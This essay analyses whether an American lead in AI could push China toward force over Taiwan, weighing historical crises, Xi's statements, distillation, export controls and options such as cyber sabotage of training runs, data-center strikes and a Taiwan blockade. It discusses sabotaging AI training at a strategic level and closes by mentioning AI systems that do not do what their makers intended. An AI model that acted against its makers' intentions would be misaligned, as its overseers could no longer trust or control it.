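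Fearon, the theorist of the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would make such an attack possible. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that the attack would be extremely complex and that nobody could test it realistically beforehand. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its systems off any network and develop other ways to deliver warheads. He concludes that even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

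Goldstein and Salib are less certain. They note that nuclear weapons use old technology and aren't connected to networks that a hacker could enter, and that seawater limits how far a submarine's sound travels. But they think AI might still get into the systems that transmit launch orders. A threatened country could respond by letting more officers order a launch or by building a system that fires automatically, and either would raise the risk of accidental nuclear war.

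All of this is untested reasoning, and a government might not wait for evidence. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warn that a state could strike first because it believed its rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent, even if the belief was wrong.

Even if Fearon is right about nuclear retaliation, China's bargaining power over Taiwan could still fall. Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear weapons deter only threats serious enough to make nuclear retaliation believable. In their example, an America that had lost the AI race could still protect its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If the United States won the race, China's warheads could similarly protect the mainland while stronger American conventional forces put Taiwan out of reach. But Beijing cares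 far more about Taiwan than Washington does about reefs in the South China Sea, so its nuclear threats over Taiwan might be more credible.

### How an AI lead compares with past triggers

The events that came before China's uses of force were mostly easy to see and to blame on someone. An AI lead is neither, although two related American policies resemble those events more closely.

| Event | Could Beijing see it? | How fast was the change? | Could it be reversed? | Was there a hostile act to blame? |
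|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian posts, 1961–62 | Yes | Months | If India withdrew or China fought | Yes |
| Missiles for Taiwan, 1957–58 | Yes | About a year | If Washington chose to | Yes |
| Visa for Taiwan's president, 1995 | Yes | Weeks | Not after the visit | Yes |
| American AI lead | Partly | Years, with jumps when new models appear | Partly, by copying | Not clearly |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Months to years | If Washington chose to | Yes |
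| AI-enabled weapons for Taiwan | Mostly | Months to years | If Washington chose to | Yes |

Even specialists disagree about whether the AI gap is growing. In the spring, CAISI said it was widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding steady. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware described Chinese developers as falling further behind. CNAS adds that AGI might arrive gradually and without outsiders being able to see it. Perceptions can also differ from test results for years. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, a researcher on China's AI industry, describes how many Americans still believe China is about to win, though tests have consistently put it months behind.

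A steady seven-month lag isn't the sudden shift that makes bargaining fail in Powell's model. But the lag could grow suddenly if AI began to do much of the work of improving AI, since the United States has far more computing power to devote to that work. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models already speed up their research. Even so, a sudden jump in the best American model would change the local military balance only after one of the slower steps above, such as building drones.

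China can also erode an American lead in AI more easily than it could reverse most of its past losses. Chinese developers have repeatedly caught up with American models within months, so Beijing need not expect waiting to hurt it. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. CNAS (2026) points out that this doesn't require stealing the stronger model, and that once one Chinese developer has done it, others can learn from that developer's model.

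But this catching up depends partly on American technology. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), by tilmanr and Schaeffer, separates what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, data and researchers from what they gain through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers so closely, about twice the present lag. It also predicts that limits on American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

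The steps that would make an American lead last would also make it look more like a decline in China's bargaining power. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by large-scale distillation. Anthropic competes with these developers and would benefit if both routes were closed, but Epoch's spending figures support its claim that they are short of computing power. If Washington and American AI companies closed both routes, China would have less reason to think that waiting would help.

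Beijing would also find it hard to treat a new AI model as a hostile act. A company usually releases one to make money, and would do so even without a dispute over Taiwan. The 1954 defense treaty and the 1995 visa, by contrast, were government decisions about Taiwan.

### Export controls and weapons for Taiwan

Export controls look more like the past triggers because a government publishes them on a known date and aims them at China. In the fall of 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centers elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed its releases as a result. China Leadership Monitor lists the loss of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment among the growing external obstacles to China's rise and expects the restrictions to continue.

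In Christensen's version, such controls could easily count as decline. They fit Fravel's version less well because they can only slow the growth of China's own forces and add nothing to the forces that Taiwan and the United States could use in a war. Bargaining power is relative, so Beijing would still lose some if the other side pulled ahead. But the loss would probably take years to show, and Beijing would find it hard to tell how much of the slowdown in its forces' growth came from the controls.

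Chip controls create less urgency for China than the American oil embargo created for Japan in 1941. Japan's navy burned its oil reserves every day, so its leaders could estimate when they would no longer be able to fight, whereas the chips China already has keep working. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and China has not gone to war over them in the four years since. Washington can also lift the controls, which gives Beijing a reason to bargain.

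AI-enabled weapons for Taiwan would fit Fravel's list best. If the United States sent the island several thousand drones that could find and hit landing craft even while China jammed their radio links, it would add a capability for fighting over the disputed area, much as it did with the Matador missiles in the 1950s. Beijing could see the deliveries and would know whom to blame. China would also have a reason to act before there were enough drones to stop a landing.

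Still, most arms sales to Taiwan, including the large ones of 1992 and 2001, did not lead directly to China using force. A drone sale would probably be more dangerous if it came with a political change, such as an American promise to defend the island, because Beijing would then lose bargaining power in two ways at once.

AI-enabled weapons also differ from the Matadors in that a software update could make drones Taiwan already owned much more effective, without a new shipment for Beijing to notice. This could make a crisis harder to manage, because Beijing might miss a real loss of bargaining power until it was too late to object, or might assume the drones had improved when they had not.

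## Do Chinese leaders see the AI gap as a loss of position?

An American AI lead could push Beijing toward using force only if Chinese leaders thought the lead was weakening their position. Xi Jinping has publicly acknowledged gaps in China's AI and told officials to work harder. None of his known statements show that he expects an American lead to last, or that he thinks China is losing its chance of gaining Taiwan because of it.

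*China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart 2025) reports that at a Washington event in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the American lead in AI hadn't done more to destabilize relations with China. Krejsa said that if he were Xi and heard what American AI companies say about transforming the economy, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". Chinese leaders may be more worried than they admit. They may also doubt that any single AI breakthrough will be decisive, or expect to catch up.

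### What Xi told the Politburo

The most direct evidence of Xi's views comes from a Politburo study session on AI that he chaired on April 25, 2025. It was the second on the subject, after one in 2018. At these sessions, an outside expert lectures China's top leaders and Xi then gives a speech. The public gets only a summary, in this case Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

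According to the summary, Xi called AI a strategic technology that was leading a new scientific and industrial revolution. He said China's overall strength in AI had leapt forward, but that the country must "face disparities head-on" and redouble its efforts. He told officials to concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software. He also listed China's advantages, including plentiful data, a "matchless" industrial system and a large market.

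Translations of the summary differ. Georgetown University's has "disparities" where the version in Business Recorder has "gaps". In Georgetown's translation, Xi urges China to "win superiority" in AI, while in Sinocism's *April Politburo study session* he urges it to "gain the advantage", which sounds less like a contest with one winner. The summary also never mentions the United States, so the gaps could include Chinese weaknesses that have little to do with an American lead.

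In any translation, Xi treated the gaps as something China could fix with more effort. A leader with a preventive motive would think that effort was failing and that waiting would make things worse. Xi may have been gloomier in the room than in the summary Xinhua published the next day for the whole country to read.

Xi has spoken more sharply about American policy than about American AI. According to China's official account of an April 2024 call, he told President Biden that China was "not going to sit back and watch" if the United States was determined to contain its high-tech development. Chinese leaders gave a similar warning about Taiwan in 1991. But Xi was objecting to deliberate restrictions by the US government, and an American company could build a better model even without those restrictions.

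### AGI in Beijing's plans

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI Plus plan for spreading AI through the economy, public services and government. The plan's targets are for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, so China could meet them with models somewhat weaker than the best American ones.

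Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes a different view of the same plan. It argues that the State Council wrote goals linked to AGI into its benchmarks for modernizing the country, and that the Beijing city government and other provincial-level governments had been including AGI in local programs since 2020. On this account, the Party wants breakthroughs so that it can control general intelligence, and wide adoption for political legitimacy and commercial value. China's leaders would then care about both the race and the spread of the technology.

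The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. The measures that the city of Beijing published in 2023 to promote it covered computing power, data, models and applications, much like any other AI policy. Counting how often the term appears could therefore make officials seem more interested in human-level AI than they are.

The same problem affects the national five-year plan that China published in March 2026. According to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the plan gives AGI less than half a sentence in about 140 pages, and the participants couldn't agree whether the phrase meant AGI at all. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that this was China's first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted sales of advanced chips. If Chinese leaders thought the restrictions had put them in a losing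 race to AGI, one might expect the plan to say more about AGI, though a public plan would be an odd place to admit they were losing.

CNAS considered four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concluded that the approach is a messy, still-developing mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and it may never be. This judgment seems the most reasonable because it allows for both ambitious companies and a more cautious government. It also means that Beijing's view could change as AGI rises in priority.

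### Companies and scientists

China's AI companies are more openly interested in AGI than its government is. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. Tencent's chief AI scientist, who used to work at OpenAI, also wants to build it, according to *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026). These views matter less than Xi's for predicting the use of force, since companies don't make that decision, but they may affect what Xi hears.

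Chinese experts also disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, predicted that it would take until at least 2034, while Elon Musk was forecasting 2026. An official who believed Li could expect to have several years to make up a lag of about seven months, and would worry about it much less than one who believed Musk.

They disagree about the route to AGI as well. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025) describes a nationwide Chinese move toward embodied AI, which puts AI into robots, drones, vehicles and other machines. It concludes that China is pursuing AGI, but by a broader range of methods than American companies. According to *American Affairs*, many Chinese supporters of embodied AI don't think larger language models will lead to AGI, and expect more from machines that improve through contact with the physical world.

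Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* gives China the lead in physical AI. An official who believes that language models alone won't lead to AGI could therefore accept every estimate of the US lead in them and still think China was winning in the area that mattered. If language models turned out to be enough, the same belief could make Beijing slow to notice its loss of position and more alarmed when it did.

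Chinese strategists also take artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. Lu Chuanying, a researcher at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, writes in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that AGI is again a central theme in AI research and policy, and that people expect it to affect far more than individual industries.

In the American argument for racing, the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks officials in Beijing know this argument but have probably not thought through its implications. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he warns that believing the other side is ahead could matter more than the actual balance. If Beijing thought American companies were close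 to AGI and were using chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider.

Triolo describes what Chinese leaders might come to believe, but he gives no evidence that they believe it now. He also criticizes American export controls, and this danger is part of his case against them. Still, he identifies a way an AI lead could become tied to Taiwan without any new weapons there.

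### AI as something like electricity

Many specialists think Beijing isn't trying to win a race to AGI. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and were not aiming for AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as "playing a different game", although they are also rushing to build world-class models. The Wire China calls the story of an escalating race to AGI powerful but misleading.

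American Affairs says that perhaps the most influential view in China, in practice and in policy, is that AI resembles electricity. It traces this view to *AI Superpowers*, a 2018 book by the Taiwanese entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee. On this view, a country doesn't lose much by getting a better generator a few months after its rival if its factories make better use of the power. Rinehart answers Krejsa's question the same way, with a strategy that puts adoption ahead of AGI.

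The AI Plus targets support this view, but Chinese companies may also have focused on applications because they lacked the chips to compete at the frontier. If so, their focus doesn't show that they are content to be behind. Tencent's recruitment suggests that some will compete at the frontier when they can.

A government that cares mainly about AI adoption could also feel threatened by chip controls. Running AI for hundreds of millions of people takes an enormous number of chips, even if none of the models is the best. Beijing could therefore not worry about a better American model and still see the controls as an attack on its economic plans.

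### The belief that time favors China

In January 2021 Xi told senior officials that time and momentum were on China's side. He was talking about China's position in the world generally, nearly two years before the first major controls on AI chips. If he still believes this and thinks it applies to AI, he has a reason to wait.

Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two or three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, and adds that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Its figure for the AI gap is smaller than most estimates, but Chinese state media have also reported a record low gap, and what leaders believe matters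 more here than the true figure.

China's purchases of American chips are another clue to how its leaders see the AI gap. Washington allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to Chinese buyers under license, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been few orders. He thought this was because China was trying to build its own chips, though he judged it to be many years behind, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If Chinese leaders feared losing a decisive race within a year or two, they would probably want every good chip they could get. Giving up computing power now to build a domestic chip industry makes sense if they expect to have the time.

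Low orders could have other causes, though. Chinese companies can rent better chips in foreign data centers or buy smuggled ones. Bessent also has an interest in showing that American policy is working. Still, the choice fits Xi's emphasis on self-reliance when he spoke to the Politburo in 2025, which Sinocism interpreted at the time as bad news for Nvidia.

Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) also saw Chinese companies adapting when they visited the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, they describe an industry that is working around its shortage of computing power through hardware, open models and data. This gives Chinese leaders some grounds for optimism. But if American models suddenly pulled far ahead and Chinese developers could no longer copy them, leaders who had counted on catching up would have to change their minds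 quickly.

### What the armed forces want from AI

The military's 2019 defense white paper comes closer to the language of decline than any other official Chinese text. It warned of "technology surprise" and a "growing technological generation gap", and said that the Chinese military still lagged far behind the world's leading ones. These passages describe a rival pulling away, but they concern military technology in general and predate the AI models that now worry Washington. Armed forces everywhere also have reason to stress their weaknesses when they want money.

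Chinese military theorists expect warfare to become "intelligentized", with AI central to command and weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the People's Liberation Army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If Chinese commanders think speed will decide a war over Taiwan, they could see an American lead in military AI as a change in the local military balance. However, Liao is describing an advantage the army hopes to gain, which is closer to a window of opportunity than to fear of decline.

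### Reactions to Mythos, Astra and the chip rules

The American models of 2026 gave Beijing a more concrete reason to worry. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release so that hackers could not exploit its cyber abilities. Soon afterwards, in May, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should work together to develop and govern AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

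Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University, suggested that the two sides could share their experience of AI's effects on society, such as youth employment. He thought it would help to discuss chip exports separately. Neither man spoke of Mythos as a threat to China's position.

Xi took a similar line in November, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, another model with strong cyber abilities. He told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In the same meeting, he said that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan. The official account presents AI and Taiwan as separate subjects and doesn't mention an AI gap.

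This calm is only weak evidence that Chinese leaders feel safe. If security officials thought an American model could break into Chinese military networks, they would have good reason to keep quiet while they looked for the flaws themselves.

Beijing reacts more angrily to chip controls. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on foreign data centers. The next day, China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met.

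Xi nevertheless went to the airport to welcome Trump on November 18, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's account of their meeting did not mention chips. Xi said the two sides should prevent escalation and manage the differences they could not yet resolve. Beijing's response to the chip rule looked much more like part of a trade dispute than like its response in 1995, when it recalled its ambassador over the visa for Taiwan's president and began military exercises.

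American officials often describe AI as a contest that the United States must win. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Chinese officials usually respond by rejecting the idea of a race. Guo called for "AI for good and for all" and a central role for the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Chinese officials may sincerely believe there is no race, but this response would also suit a government that knows it is behind.

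On December 1, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, denied that the United States was pursuing the "strangulation of China" and said he thought the Chinese understood this. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that he also insisted on a regional balance of power that favored Washington. Colby wants his policy to look reassuring, so his opinion is weak evidence of Xi's. His denial does suggest that he thinks some people in Beijing suspect the United States of trying to strangle China.

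### The US–China AI dialogue

According to China, the AI dialogue that Xi and Trump agreed on in May began in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first exchange during trade talks in the United States. Xi then visited Washington, where he and Trump agreed on another round in November and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

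The White House called the two countries' AI dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry kept "AI" and said only that it respected the American wording. Beijing may not want to endorse the idea of a decisive technology, or it may simply not want to use Trump's vocabulary, so the difference in names is weak evidence of how it sees AI.

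The dialogue has produced little that outsiders can check. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But as of November 17, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or which incidents would require a warning, and neither had announced a separate date for the November round, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo told VOA that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents.

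After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024, Xi and Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations now allow.

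Willingness to talk doesn't show that Beijing feels secure. China held regular talks with the United States in Geneva until a few months before it shelled Jinmen in 1958, and it was still seeking negotiations with India in 1962. It would be more worrying if Beijing walked out because it had decided that talking was useless, as it did about Taiwan in late 1957.

### What perceived decline would look like

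In the older cases, historians can show that Chinese leaders perceived a decline because historians know what some of those leaders said in private. The table lists the equivalent of each kind of evidence for the AI case.

| What leaders said or concluded in private | What the equivalent would be for AI | What is public so far |
|---|---|---|
| July 1954: Mao wanted to stop a US–Taiwan treaty before it was signed | Xi wants to stop an American breakthrough before it happens | Xi told officials to improve China's own AI |
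| July 1954: Mao said further delay would be a serious political mistake | Xi says that waiting will let AI put Taiwan out of reach | Xi spoke of a critical moment for AI, without mentioning Taiwan |
| Late 1957: leaders concluded that talks could not win Taiwan | Leaders conclude that talks cannot loosen chip controls or limit American AI | Beijing is still talking |
| August 1962: General Lei reported that measures short of fighting had failed | Advisers report that Chinese chips and copied models cannot close the gap | Officials still promote self-reliance, and state media report a shrinking gap |

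Nothing in the last column amounts to perceived decline, but the public evidence would likely look the same even if leaders were worried in private. The private remarks of 1954 and 1962 became public only after 35 to 40 years. If Xi said something similar about AI in 2026, outsiders might not learn of it until the 2060s.

The lack of private evidence should therefore change an estimate very little. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Chinese leaders privately see the American lead as decline, and a 10 percent chance that outsiders would have found out by now if they did. Having heard nothing, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 28 percent.

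Internal Party documents sometimes leak, as a 1996 Central Committee document on Xinjiang did. A similar document that linked American AI to Taiwan would be far stronger evidence of how Chinese leaders see the AI gap than any speech about innovation.

Public warnings may come sooner, as the *People's Daily* article on liberating Taiwan did in 1954. A comparable sign now would be a state media campaign blaming American AI for Taiwan's continued separation, especially if officials also stopped claiming that China was catching up.

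## What could Beijing do if it saw an AI lead as decline?

In its territorial disputes, China used force to take land, as when it gained the rest of the Paracels in 1974, or to show that it would fight for its claim, as when it stopped India from setting up more posts in 1962. Neither would do much to reduce an American AI lead, which consists mostly of data centers, skilled staff and software in the United States, where China can't seize them by force. A show of resolve might discourage Washington from sending AI-enabled weapons to Taiwan, but American companies would keep building better models.

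Beijing would have other options, most of them much cheaper than fighting. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Option | Likely effect on the American lead | Cost to China | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster catch-up at home | Shrinks it slowly | Money and talent | Too few chips |
| Espionage and copying | Keeps it to months | Low | Tighter American security and controls |
| Limits on mineral exports | Small, but useful in bargaining | Lost sales | Buyers find other suppliers |
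| Cyber sabotage | Delays of weeks or months | Low | Discovery and retaliation |
| Blockade of Taiwan | Slows the growth of American computing power | Very high | War with the United States |
| Strikes on American data centers | Large only if China destroyed many of them | Extreme | Nuclear war |
| Negotiation | Depends on the agreement | Low | Washington breaks or evades the agreement |

### Catching up, copying and bargaining

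China might not want to stop American AI research. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could let the United States reach AGI first, expecting China to make better use of the technology. Espionage would then be a priority, and an attack could be counterproductive because it would damage the research that China hoped to copy. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

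The estimates of China's lag suggest, roughly, that an attack could leave it further behind. If Chinese models are seven months behind and sabotage delays the leading American developers by three months, the lag falls to four months. But Washington might respond by cutting off the chips and model access that help Chinese developers keep up. ChinaTalk estimated that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers so closely. Even after subtracting the three-month delay, China would be 10 or 11 months behind, compared with seven before the sabotage.

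Beijing could catch up with a rival's model at once by stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A shortage of chips would still limit how many copies China could run, so theft would help most with tasks that need only a few copies.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple game to study when two countries would race. Each country chooses between a baseline approach and a faster one that gives less priority to managing risks. One country reaches AGI first, and the other receives only what it gains by adopting the technology later. If the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risks of hurrying, both countries tend to race. If the risks are larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

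The model treats the two countries as equals, although their computing power is unequal. It is still useful because B depends on how easily the second country can adopt the first country's advances. If Beijing expects to adopt American breakthroughs within months, B is close to A and coming second is tolerable. Measures that prolong an American lead reduce B, which gives China more reason to race or interfere.

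Limits on mineral exports would pressure Washington without directly affecting its AI lead. In October 2025 China announced broad new controls on rare earth metals, then suspended them weeks later as part of a trade truce. A long cutoff would hurt American car and weapons makers well before it slowed an AI company. It would also push other countries to open their own mines and refineries, which would weaken China's leverage. China could probably best use the threat to get Washington to loosen chip controls, the part of American policy that Beijing complains about most.

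Governments could negotiate over chip controls more easily than over AI research, because both sides can see whether a shipment of chips has arrived. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that limits on AI itself would be very hard to verify because its civilian and military uses look almost the same. Inspectors would need access to algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which could reveal commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware or digital watermarks, to make military AI recognizable. Beijing might then have a better idea of the military AI it faced, but it would still be behind.

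### Sabotage and strikes

Of the ways Beijing could attack the American lead itself, cyber sabotage would take the fewest resources. Chinese hackers could corrupt the data or software that a company uses for training, or interfere with a data center's power and cooling. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so an attack they noticed quickly might set them back only days. A subtle attack could do more harm, because they might not know which saved copies to trust.

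Past cyberattacks give reason to doubt that sabotage would do lasting damage. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, points out that cyberattacks have been costly but have never disabled a whole society. Russia's attacks did not disable Ukraine, although Russia had every reason to use its full cyber capabilities. Disrupting one company's training run would be much easier. But several American companies are close to the frontier, so China would have to disrupt all of them at about the same time and keep doing so.

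Mueller expects small, deniable attacks to be the hardest to deter. A threat of retaliation has little effect on an attacker that thinks nobody will identify it, and if the attack takes almost no resources, even a small chance of success may be enough to justify it. He notes that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. Retaliation in kind could also fail because a country that was losing the race might be happy to sacrifice its own AI industry if its rival lost a better one.

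Missiles could do more damage than hackers, but there would be no doubt about who had fired them. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. Attacking data centers on the American mainland would be far more dangerous. Crippling an industry as large as America's would also take many strikes, and it is hard to imagine Washington treating them as a limited attack.

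### Taiwan and its chip factories

An AI lead and the older territorial disputes overlap most in Taiwan, because American AI companies depend on chips made there. A Chinese blockade could both serve a territorial goal and slow American AI.

If Taiwan stopped exporting chips, the effect on AI would be slow and would hurt both sides. Chips already in data centers would keep working, so the United States would keep its roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power, and China could reduce that advantage only as fast as it made its own chips. Newer American factories would replace part of the lost supply. Chinese companies would also suffer, because the foreign data centers they rent and many of the chips they smuggle rely on production in Taiwan.

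Capturing the factories would probably not give China the chips either, though China could be fairly sure of denying them to others. The factories need machines, materials and software from the United States, Japan and Europe, whose governments could cut off supplies. Engineers could flee, and the fighting could ruin the equipment.

A blockade meant only to slow American AI would make sense if Chinese leaders thought the next year or two of chip deliveries would give Washington a decisive advantage. Nothing they are known to have said suggests that they think this. More plausibly, Beijing would already be losing hope, for political or military reasons, of gaining Taiwan, and the AI lead would make it less willing to wait. This would fit Fravel's account, in which a threat elsewhere makes a state more sensitive to decline in a dispute.

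A war that had little to do with AI could also lead to attacks on data centers. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either country might attack the other's AI industry to coerce it or to weaken its armed forces.

### What would make an attack more likely?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war over AGI. Their four variables are the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The newsletter Import AI quotes these variables from a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

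The danger that China uses force is greatest if its leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that the first country's advantage will last. If the advantage were purely economic, China would have time to respond before it affected the forces near Taiwan. If the change were slow, Beijing could rearm or look for a deal. If the advantage were temporary, Beijing could wait, and a temporary advantage seems closest to what Chinese officials say they expect.

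**How well an attack would work.** Leaders have little reason to attack if the rival would recover quickly. Past attacks on nuclear programs could concentrate on a few facilities, whereas American AI is spread across many companies and sites, and its researchers would still know how to build the models after an attack. Sabotage would be more useful if China needed only a few months' delay, for example because it was about to catch up, but then China would also have less need for it.

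The consequences of an attack for China could range from almost none, if a hacking attempt failed, to nuclear war. China would also stand to lose what it now gets from its relationship with the United States, such as export markets, American chips and models to copy. Tighter controls could increase Beijing's sense of decline and, by removing most of these benefits, leave it with less to lose by attacking.

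Beijing's response would depend partly on whether it thought conflict with the United States was inevitable. A leader who expects to fight eventually will mainly consider when to do it. If Beijing expected such a war, the reason would most likely be Taiwan. If Xi thought war over the island was unavoidable, he might prefer to fight before Taiwan and the United States had large numbers of AI-enabled weapons. Those weapons would give him much less reason to act if he thought the dispute could stay quiet for decades.

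Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. At present, that would make the United States the more likely attacker, which agrees with Levy's view that weaker states rarely fight preventive wars. Chinese leaders could therefore fear an attack on their own AI industry, and might see American preparations for one as a further loss.

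A RAND exercise gives some evidence that beliefs about AGI affect the advice people give in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants advised a simulated American national security adviser during an AI crisis. Those who expected AGI to give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses. The exercise concerned American policy, so it is only indirect evidence about Beijing, and people may recommend risks in an exercise that they would avoid in office.

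### Could threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take a much more alarming view of preventive attack but think the threat of it could be useful. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* concerns AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state would feel its survival was at stake if a rival either had sole control of such a system or lost control of it, so the state would disable the rival's project before it was finished. In their view, if every government knew this, none would dare to bid openly for dominance.

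They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to physically damaging a data center. They combine this threat with efforts to stay competitive and to stop the uncontrolled spread of AI technology such as advanced chips. Their argument doesn't depend on a territorial dispute, so it is closer to Christensen's version of the decline argument than to Fravel's.

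RAND researchers disagreed almost at once in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doesn't find the threat credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strong against a plan that depends on missile strikes, but weaker against covert sabotage, which could begin with a single company.

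His point about timing applies to both kinds of attack. In 1962 Beijing could count India's new posts. It has no such way to tell when an American AI project has become dangerous enough to attack, and specialists disagree about whether the present gap is growing. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other with near-paranoia, ready to act on a misreading. He also argues that the Cold War threat was stable because each side could retaliate after an attack, whereas a threat to attack first would be destabilizing.

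Mazarr also objects that a country could reach superintelligence before its rival attacked and then use it to block the attack. This objection would be serious if superintelligence arrived suddenly and gave its owner complete superiority. But he expects it to develop gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country gains control. If he is right, there is less reason to threaten sabotage.

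China's own record is another reason for doubt. The shelling of Jinmen in 1954 probably helped bring about the US-Taiwan defense treaty that Mao was trying to prevent. Sabotage of an American AI company could similarly lead Washington to take over the company's security, move its work to protected sites and spend more on that work. The threat of sabotage might deter a government that was unsure about racing, but it could make a government that had already decided to race move faster.

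*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American and Chinese choices as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. Adding decisive weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse. Cooperation may become possible if the model includes shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or a system that doesn't do what its makers intended.

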